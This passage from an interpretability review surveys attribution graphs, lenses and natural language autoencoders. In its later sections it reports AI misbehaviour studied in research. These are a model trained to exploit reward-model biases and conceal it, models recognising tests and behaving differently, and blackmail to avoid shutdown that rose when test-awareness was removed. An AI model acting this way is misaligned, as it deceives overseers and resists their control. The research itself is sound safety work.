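Removing the curve's subspace harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt with 42 characters on the current line, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a break, as expected if the model reads the count from these dimensions.

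The model encodes the width of the previous line on a similar curve, and certain attention heads compare that width with the character count. To simplify, suppose both curves are circles, with a count of *i* at angle θ*i* and a width of *k* at angle θ*k*. Their dot product, which determines how strongly a head attends, is cos(θ(*k* − *i*)) and peaks when the count equals the width. If the head rotates the count forward by five characters' worth of angle, the peak moves to the point where five characters remain. If the model encoded both numbers along a straight line instead, the dot product would increase with both and have no peak to mark the approaching end of the line of text.

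The measurements fit this account. In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and the matching line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the head's weights transform them, the similarity is almost 1, and it peaks for widths slightly larger than the count. Several heads rotate the curve by different amounts. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the heads' combined output is different for each distance. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

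Gurnee and colleagues also tried to disrupt the mechanism. Some of the heads that count characters also attend to the string "@@", which appears in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it and the model became much less likely to predict a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The result supports their account of what these heads do, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve.

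### Covering a curve with latents

Researchers can also describe the same count with a dictionary instead of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. About two are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve with only slight kinks. One could object that the curve is therefore unnecessary, because enough latents can cover any curve.

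The objection is right that a dictionary can hold the information, but it leaves open how many latents to use. Engels and colleagues point out that two latents could span a circle, but both would have to be active at once, so the sparsity penalty is lower with many latents. Suppose *n* latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1. Any point on the circle is a combination of the two nearest latents, and halfway between them their total activation is 1/cos(180°/*n*). That is 1.41 for four latents, 1.05 for ten and 1.0005 for a hundred. An L1 penalty therefore keeps falling as latents are added, so their number depends on the size of the dictionary, not on the circle.

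In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two descriptions hold nearly the same information but are not equally easy to use. A list of ten latents doesn't show that they have an order, so a reader has to work that out by comparing their directions or responses. The rotation is even harder to see. If ten latents cover the count and ten cover the width, an attention head's effect becomes a table of 100 weights, and the table doesn't show the rule that the head compares the two with a fixed offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax". *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a self-published follow-up, found latents in open models that respond most at particular positions in a line, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

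The dictionary was nevertheless essential to the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and interventions without it and made little progress, partly because they didn't know to distinguish the current count from the line width. They identified both quantities through latents in an attribution graph, which traces how latents influence one another on a single prompt. Even then, they had dozens of similar-looking latents and could tell them apart only after testing them on text wrapped at known widths.

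A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and describe separate points as a curve, as may have happened with the weekdays. This mistake seems less likely for line length. Character counts are whole numbers, but probes trained to read the count are typically off by about five, so neighbouring counts overlap, unlike the seven weekdays.

### Searching for curves directly

Line length was convenient to study because the researchers could calculate the right value at every token. Nobody can do that for an unknown quantity, so Gurnee and colleagues called for methods that detect curves without labels. Grouping similar latents, as Engels and colleagues did, partly meets this need, but it can find only what the dictionary has captured.

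Gupta and colleagues list several attempts from 2026. Bhalla and colleagues treat recovering manifolds as a goal of feature discovery, and Modell extends probing to manifolds in superposition. Tiblias and colleagues use an explicitly hypothesis-driven approach, in which a person still proposes the structure. Wurgaft and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the average activations for known values. For the days of the week, the curve joins the averages in calendar order.

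Researchers have to know which seven words to compare, but they don't have to supply the order of the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the seven weekday averages followed the calendar every time. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so this is unlikely to be luck.

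## Graphs of a model's computation on a single prompt

Dictionaries and curves describe the activations at one place in a network, but not how a latent in one layer leads to a latent in a later layer and then to the next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these steps as an attribution graph. Most nodes are latents, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Each graph accounts for one predicted token on one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found the latents for line length in such a graph.

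### Imitating an MLP

An SAE reconstructs activations, so it can't show how an MLP produced them. Thousands of neurons lie between a latent before the MLP and a latent after it, and each neuron's response to one latent depends on everything else the neuron receives. A transcoder replaces those neurons. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each transcoder latent reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, so researchers can directly calculate its effect on a later latent.

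Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ Σᵢ aᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→ℓ)

where k runs over the layers up to and including ℓ, aᵢ(k) is the activation of latent i in layer k, and dᵢ(k→ℓ) is the vector which that latent writes to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared error over all layers together, plus the sparsity penalty.

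Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer latents and 3.7 with ordinary ones. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activated more Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into latents in layer 1. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model works that way, the cross-layer graph misdescribes it.

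The design also takes a lot of compute to train, because the number of connections between layers grows with the square of the model's depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Their largest one, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million latents.

### The replacement model

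A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. Its small errors add up from layer to layer, so it often predicts a different token than the original model. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two changes to the replacement model, producing a local replacement model.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt, then freeze the attention scores and the factors that rescale the residual stream before it enters each component at their values from that run. The heads still carry information between tokens, but in fixed proportions. Without this freezing, changing a latent could also change where a head attends, and the latent's effect would no longer be proportional to its activation.

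They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or labels. With the corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output. The corrections guarantee this match for any transcoder, however bad, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

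### Edges, pruning and grouping

An edge's weight is the source latent's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength. Let **d** be the vector the source has written to the residual stream and **e** the direction the target's encoder reads. If both are at the same token, the direct connection has strength **e** · **d**, ignoring the frozen rescaling. If an attention head carries the information from another token, the strength is α **e** · (W**d**), where α is the frozen attention score and W is the head's matrix. Researchers add up the strengths of all paths, including those through several heads.

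For example, a source with activation 4 and connection strength 0.5 has an edge of 2. If another latent contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the target's encoder receives 3 in total, and the target is active if 3 is above its threshold. The incoming edges always add up to the target's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, each entry is one node's share of another's input. If a latent supplies half of the output's input, and a second latent supplies 40% of the first one's, the second has an influence of 0.2 on the output along that path. The sum

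B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence along paths of every length. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. One graph had 55 nodes left at this setting and 236 when they kept 95%.

The researchers then group similar nodes by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts and spellings. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for this task. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The simple diagrams in their papers therefore depend partly on their judgement.

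Others can now make such graphs with an open library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, connected to Neuronpedia.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

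The graph contained both steps. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital. The two paths met at latents that promote "Austin". A path that skipped the intermediate step also contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

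In the most direct test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in some places that aren't US states also worked, but needed stronger activations.

A list of active latents would also have included Texas, but a Texas latent could be active just because Dallas is associated with Texas, without the model using it to answer. The graph's edges suggested that the answer depended on the Texas latent, and the swap confirmed this. Someone with only the list could have tried the same swap, but with about 235 latents active at an average token, they wouldn't have known which ones to change, or that the state and the request for a capital followed separate paths.

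The results for intermediate latents are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers hold the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer match the graph by construction. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention during their interventions and usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. Lindsey and colleagues sensibly put most weight on changes in the model's output.

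### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a carrot, ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers expected latents for the rhyme and latents for the meaning to combine when the model reached the last word.

The graph led back to the line break before the second line. There, latents for the sound of "it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end that line. These fed into latents that promoted "rabbit" several words later. The model had apparently selected candidate rhymes before writing the line.

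To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated one for "green" at each token position in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also report that the planned word influences how the model writes the rest of the line.

A dictionary might well contain a latent labelled "rabbit", and a list of active latents might include it at the line break, where it would look like a mistake or a leftover from "carrot". The graph's edge from this latent to the end of the next line shows its role in choosing the word there. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right latents.

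### Adding 36 and 59

In arithmetic, researchers can check a latent's label completely. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each latent's activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, the activations of a latent that depends on the total form diagonal stripes, and those of a latent that depends on the final digits form a regular pattern of dots.

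Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had several parallel paths. On one, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a latent for that pair of digits, which activated latents for sums ending in 5. Other paths tracked the size of the numbers with varying precision and put the total near 92. Together, the paths gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The latent for the pair of digits is a necessary intermediate step. Suppose a latent's input is f(x) + g(y), with a separate contribution from each number. Then

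[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If each number contributes separately to a latent's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A latent whose threshold is exceeded on both of the first two sums must therefore also be active on at least one of the other two, so no single latent can pick out sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. The model has to recognise particular pairs first, and the graph shows where it does so.

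The interventions mostly supported this account. Reversing the latents for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last digit but left the size of the answer largely intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But reversing the latents for the 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the last place would give 92. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

Before the researchers had the grids, they thought the latent for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 often followed in the examples. They ask how many similar mistakes they must be making with latents for vaguer things, such as refusing a request.

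Other researchers have described addition in language models with circles, as the previous section explained. Ameisen and colleagues think their latents show coarse and fine versions of the same method, though some latents, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't correspond to any simple combination of waves. They don't claim that latents are the most economical way to divide up the calculation.

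### A mechanism researchers already knew

In all these cases, the researchers learned the mechanism from the graph itself. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* instead starts from a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had explained in 2023. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to complete the year with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had traced this to particular MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

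Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 Small and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. It then varied the starting year and measured how much the most influential latents promoted each possible completion.

The method did find relevant latents. The one that contributed most to the answer "18" activated in ordinary text just before the larger numbers in a series, including a date in Roman numerals. But in Goodfire's measurements it promoted years above about 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the starting year was 90. Another latent affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, although the task requires larger ones.

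One unexpected latent promoted even numbers after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, it activated just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general. The earlier study found no clear equivalent.

Goodfire concludes that the method takes much less work than the original experiments but gives a less tidy picture. This seems a fair reading. The neurons form a general rule for comparing years, whereas several of the latents look like entries in a lookup table. Choosing the latents with a single prompt may partly explain this, since a latent specific to 11 would rank highly on that prompt. Goodfire also measured each latent's contribution in isolation, so the test can't show which description is closer to how GPT-2 works.

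### How closely a graph follows the model

Without error corrections, the best replacement model for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire reports 59% for GPT-2 Small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that nobody has adequately tested such agreement on unusual inputs or established it for larger models. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

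These figures don't measure a graph's accuracy, because the graph includes the corrections. A better test is to change a latent and compare the effects in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graph is more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

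Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes that show only a small part of what the model does. The failures have several causes:

- **Error nodes can fill the graph.** When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, and nobody could trace the refusal back to its source.
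- **Inactive latents don't appear.** Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which latents for familiar names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to see what switched those latents off. They found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".
- **Latents can be too narrow.** Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve.

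Each graph also describes only one prompt. Researchers can calculate connection strengths that apply to every prompt, but these link millions of latents, including many that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often both latents are active removes many of the irrelevant connections, but it also hides cases where one latent consistently suppresses another, because the two are then never active together.

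### What frozen attention hides

A graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that token. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The known explanation is an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the predicted one. Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods explain this case better.

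The problem is worse when nobody knows in advance how the model computes its answer. Researchers gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced this choice to the letter B beside 1945 but omitted how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers searched by hand and found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They still had to guess how the latents guided attention.

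An attention score depends on two tokens, so researchers could explain it by pairs of latents, one from each token. With 235 latents active at each token, a single score could involve about 55,000 pairs. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, in which case explaining them one at a time could mislead.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Draye and colleagues that instead reduces the number of attention links, by fine-tuning a trained language model with a penalty on how many tokens each head attends to. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and the graphs were easier to analyse because fewer components came between one latent and the next. But the graphs describe the fine-tuned model, which differs somewhat from the original, and a shorter list of attention links still doesn't explain why the model formed them. Barez and colleagues' survey lists modelling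 attention patterns as an open question for cross-layer transcoders.

Wu and Barez (2026) do not use a replacement model. According to the survey, they adapted an older method to work on individual prompts. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between the model's own components matters. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, so the graph has no transcoder errors, but these nodes are much harder to label than latents.

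Gao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron has few inputs, and the circuit for a given task is much smaller. These models perform worse than dense models of the same size, and according to the survey, the approach remains difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Published uses of cross-layer transcoders are still rare. Besides the original papers, Barez and colleagues list Goodfire's test, an open-source extension and a 2026 study of how models represent different languages. They say uses are rare because the transcoders are difficult to train and the graphs are complicated to use.

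## Translating activations into words

An attribution graph makes sense only after someone has worked out what each of its latents stands for. Other methods turn an activation into words directly. The simplest produce a ranked list of tokens, and the newest produce several paragraphs.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A transformer's output matrix turns the final residual stream into token scores called logits. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied this matrix to the residual stream in the middle of the network. This "logit lens" shows which tokens would score highest if the model skipped its remaining layers. Researchers can apply it at each layer to see how the prediction develops.

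The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction that the output matrix reads. This is roughly true in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and few additions remain. In earlier layers, the top tokens are often meaningless. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the output matrix uses only the first to score "spider". If a middle layer stores the concept at (0, 1) and a later layer responds by adding (1, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 at the middle layer, even though the concept is there.

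The tuned lens applies a learned linear map at each layer before the output step. Researchers train the map so that the result matches the model's final prediction, which corrects for changes between layers in the direction that represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a side effect of this training in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to identify "spider" before it can reach 8. A lens trained to match the final prediction tends to show 8 early and miss "spider".

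### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues calculate their map from the model's own derivatives. For a middle layer ℓ, they compute how much each coordinate of the final residual stream would change if each coordinate of the middle one changed slightly. These derivatives form a matrix called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over a thousand texts and, within each text, over every token t and every token t′ from t onwards:

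J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where W is the output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) leaves every h unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the two-coordinate example, J(ℓ) sends (x, y) to (x + y, y), so (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) and "spider" gets a score of 1.

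Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. On the prompt about webs, a push towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. Few other texts are about how many legs a spider has, so averaging over a thousand texts mainly leaves the effect of making "spider" more likely to appear at some point in the output.

Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these vectors could describe any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points they can reach by adding up only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An algorithm picks the few vectors that best approximate a given activation. The result resembles the sparse dictionary of an SAE, except that each entry comes with its token, so nobody has to label it.

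### Words the model did not write

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers the lens gave noise, and in the last few it gave the next token. In the layers between, it often gave words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens's top word was "orange". When another model, Claude Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in successively later layers.

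The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation on the prompt about webs, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to use "spider" before it has computed 8, because swapping the answers directly took effect later in the network than swapping the middle step did. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained a little of the answer "8".

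This test risks being circular, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's output, so changing them should change the output. To address this, they found directions for the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space carried only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, and only 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is much better evidence that the model reasons with this small part of its activations, at least on short factual questions.

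The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. Two of the scientists who developed that theory, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Their questions also led to changes in the paper before its release. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the interventions don't depend on the answer.

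### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To test what the rest can do without it, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space part. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

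The researchers also returned to the line-break task. When the model continued wrapped text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties made no difference. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. After the same replacement, it answered 65.

The earlier study of line breaks had found that another Claude model encodes the character count along a curve. The lens gives only a list of words, which can't show that curve, so someone using the lens alone might have concluded that a model continuing text doesn't count characters.

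In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell, but accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step dropped to near zero in the strongest version of the test. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

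The lens can miss concepts even when there are words for them. It covers only concepts that can be expressed in a single token, and important ones often take several. Swaps of small numbers often failed, and the researchers can't tell whether the model calculates with these numbers outside the J-space or uses directions that don't match the number tokens. They also can't tell whether the lens fails in the first third of the network or there is nothing there yet to put into words.

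### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

A list of tokens is a poor way to express a thought such as "the user's first language is probably Russian". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a language model to write free text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the original activation from it.

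Training lowers the error

Loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description that the verbalizer wrote for activation h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because a gradient can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

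This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this warm start, the descriptions accounted for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Full training raised that share to 60–80%.

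The warm start also influences what the descriptions contain. The researchers asked Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They acknowledge that this is a leading question, and they did not study the resulting biases carefully. The descriptions, like optimised images of neurons, are readable partly because of choices the researchers made.

The descriptions can still lead to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such pairs. This confirms the guess even if the descriptions are unreliable,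 because the training data exist independently of the NLA.

### An auditing game

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model whose hidden motive the researchers already knew. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model using various sets of tools, and succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour.

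| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools | Won 12–15% of the time |
| First stage only, which includes the documents about the study | Did well by searching alone | No better |
| All stages | Won less often than with the first stage only | Won more often than without an NLA |

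SAEs did not reliably help in any of these settings. They had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. Neither the NLA's nor the SAE's own training included the documents about the invented study, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. An auditor of a real model could also start an NLA from a copy of that model.

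The gap is large, but the agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. Some choices also made the test easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a relevant latent. Another NLA, trained at a later layer, described individual biases but not the motive. The choice of layer doesn't explain the advantage over SAEs, because the SAE used the same layer as the first NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems fair, since the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it helps a tool that reads activations.

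Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden motive. The logit lens showed neither word. A reader of the J-lens output still has to guess how the two words are related, whereas the NLA's descriptions sometimes referred to known biases of reward models or even named the Oxford study.

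### False details in good reconstructions

A description can be false and still rebuild an activation fairly well. Suppose the directions **t**, **u** and **w** represent Korean history, one king and a different king. Each has length 1, they are at right angles to each other, and the average activation is zero. The activation **t** + ½**u** then has a squared length of 1.25. If the description names the wrong king, the reconstructor returns **t** + ½**w**. The squared error is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, so the false description accounts for 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 60%, of the variance. A description that gives only the topic has a squared error of ¼ and accounts for 80%. Training should favour leaving the name out, but a score of 60% doesn't guarantee that the details are right.

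Real NLAs make this kind of mistake. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that the text did not name. For the prompt of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, another contained the false claim that the context included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the original texts. It marked a substantial share as false, and this share stayed about the same throughout the NLAs' training. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

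When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim also worsened it more if the claim was related to the text. But both patterns were too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

The two copies could in principle pass information through a hidden code, such as the order of the paragraphs, that a human reader would miss, so the researchers tested for one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. Removing contradictions from the descriptions worsened it more, which the researchers expected because this deletes information. The result also suggests that the reconstructor can use statements that can't all be true, perhaps as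 hints about several possibilities.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. There is usually no such way to check the more interesting claims, which are about what the model is doing with the text. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, accepts that the method works but criticises Anthropic's announcement for skipping structural problems. The announcement does omit the warm start, which readers need to know about to judge where the wording comes from.

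### Suspicion of being tested

One of the main uses of NLA descriptions is detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so, which is also the hardest case to check. Developers test how a model behaves in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would otherwise. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of such recognition 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a benchmark of programming problems and below 1% on ordinary conversations.

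Researchers can't directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the NLA's figures rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, the figures fell or stayed the same. These results suggest that the figures track something real, but they are not probabilities. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per conversation and counted the conversation if any of the resulting descriptions showed signs of recognition, so a larger sample could have given a higher figure.

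The method also missed clear cases. In a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test more often than the NLA detected that it recognized one. The small sample explains part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark didn't reflect it.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened in a similar blackmail scenario. They removed the vectors for selected words, such as "fake" and "fictional", that the J-lens showed while Sonnet 4.5 read the prompts. The share of answers in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. So the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though it still refused in most runs.

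### What free text makes easier and harder

A latent with a short label lets researchers check any activation for one specific thing, such as the Arabic direction. A free-text description can also reveal things they hadn't thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would ever have used a more targeted tool to check whether the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian.

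The researchers also trained some verbalizers to answer direct questions about an activation. Rewording a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points, and the verbalizers could confidently make up answers. Because a question indicates what kind of answer is expected, the verbalizer can guess. An unprompted remark that the user seems Russian is therefore better evidence than a "yes" to "Is the user Russian?"

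Free text also makes some interventions easier to set up. For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. The model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its other attempts were odd. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model more likely to give the odd number the user had requested. The second result is better evidence that the description captured a step in the model's reasoning, because the edit didn't contain the answer.

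NLA descriptions are harder to verify than the labels given to latents. A latent's activation comes from a single weighted sum, so researchers know exactly which direction it measures. They can also collect every passage on which it is active and find the exceptions to its label. The NLA's verbalizer writes a new description each time, and no one can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer and describe something that the original model never computed. Barez and colleagues treat the general approach as models interpreting themselves, and separately discuss how to validate the output of such models.

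Some information may have no description. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other tools can detect it. An NLA also describes one activation at a time, so it can't show how the representation of a quantity curves through several dimensions or how one layer's result leads to the next layer's. The descriptions account for 60–80% of the variance, so the text leaves out at least a fifth of it and doesn't show what is missing.

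An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use its descriptions to form a hypothesis and other methods to test it. In one case, they rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph then showed that latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question and outweighed a latent for the tool's 92.

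## The 2026 case for reading single neurons

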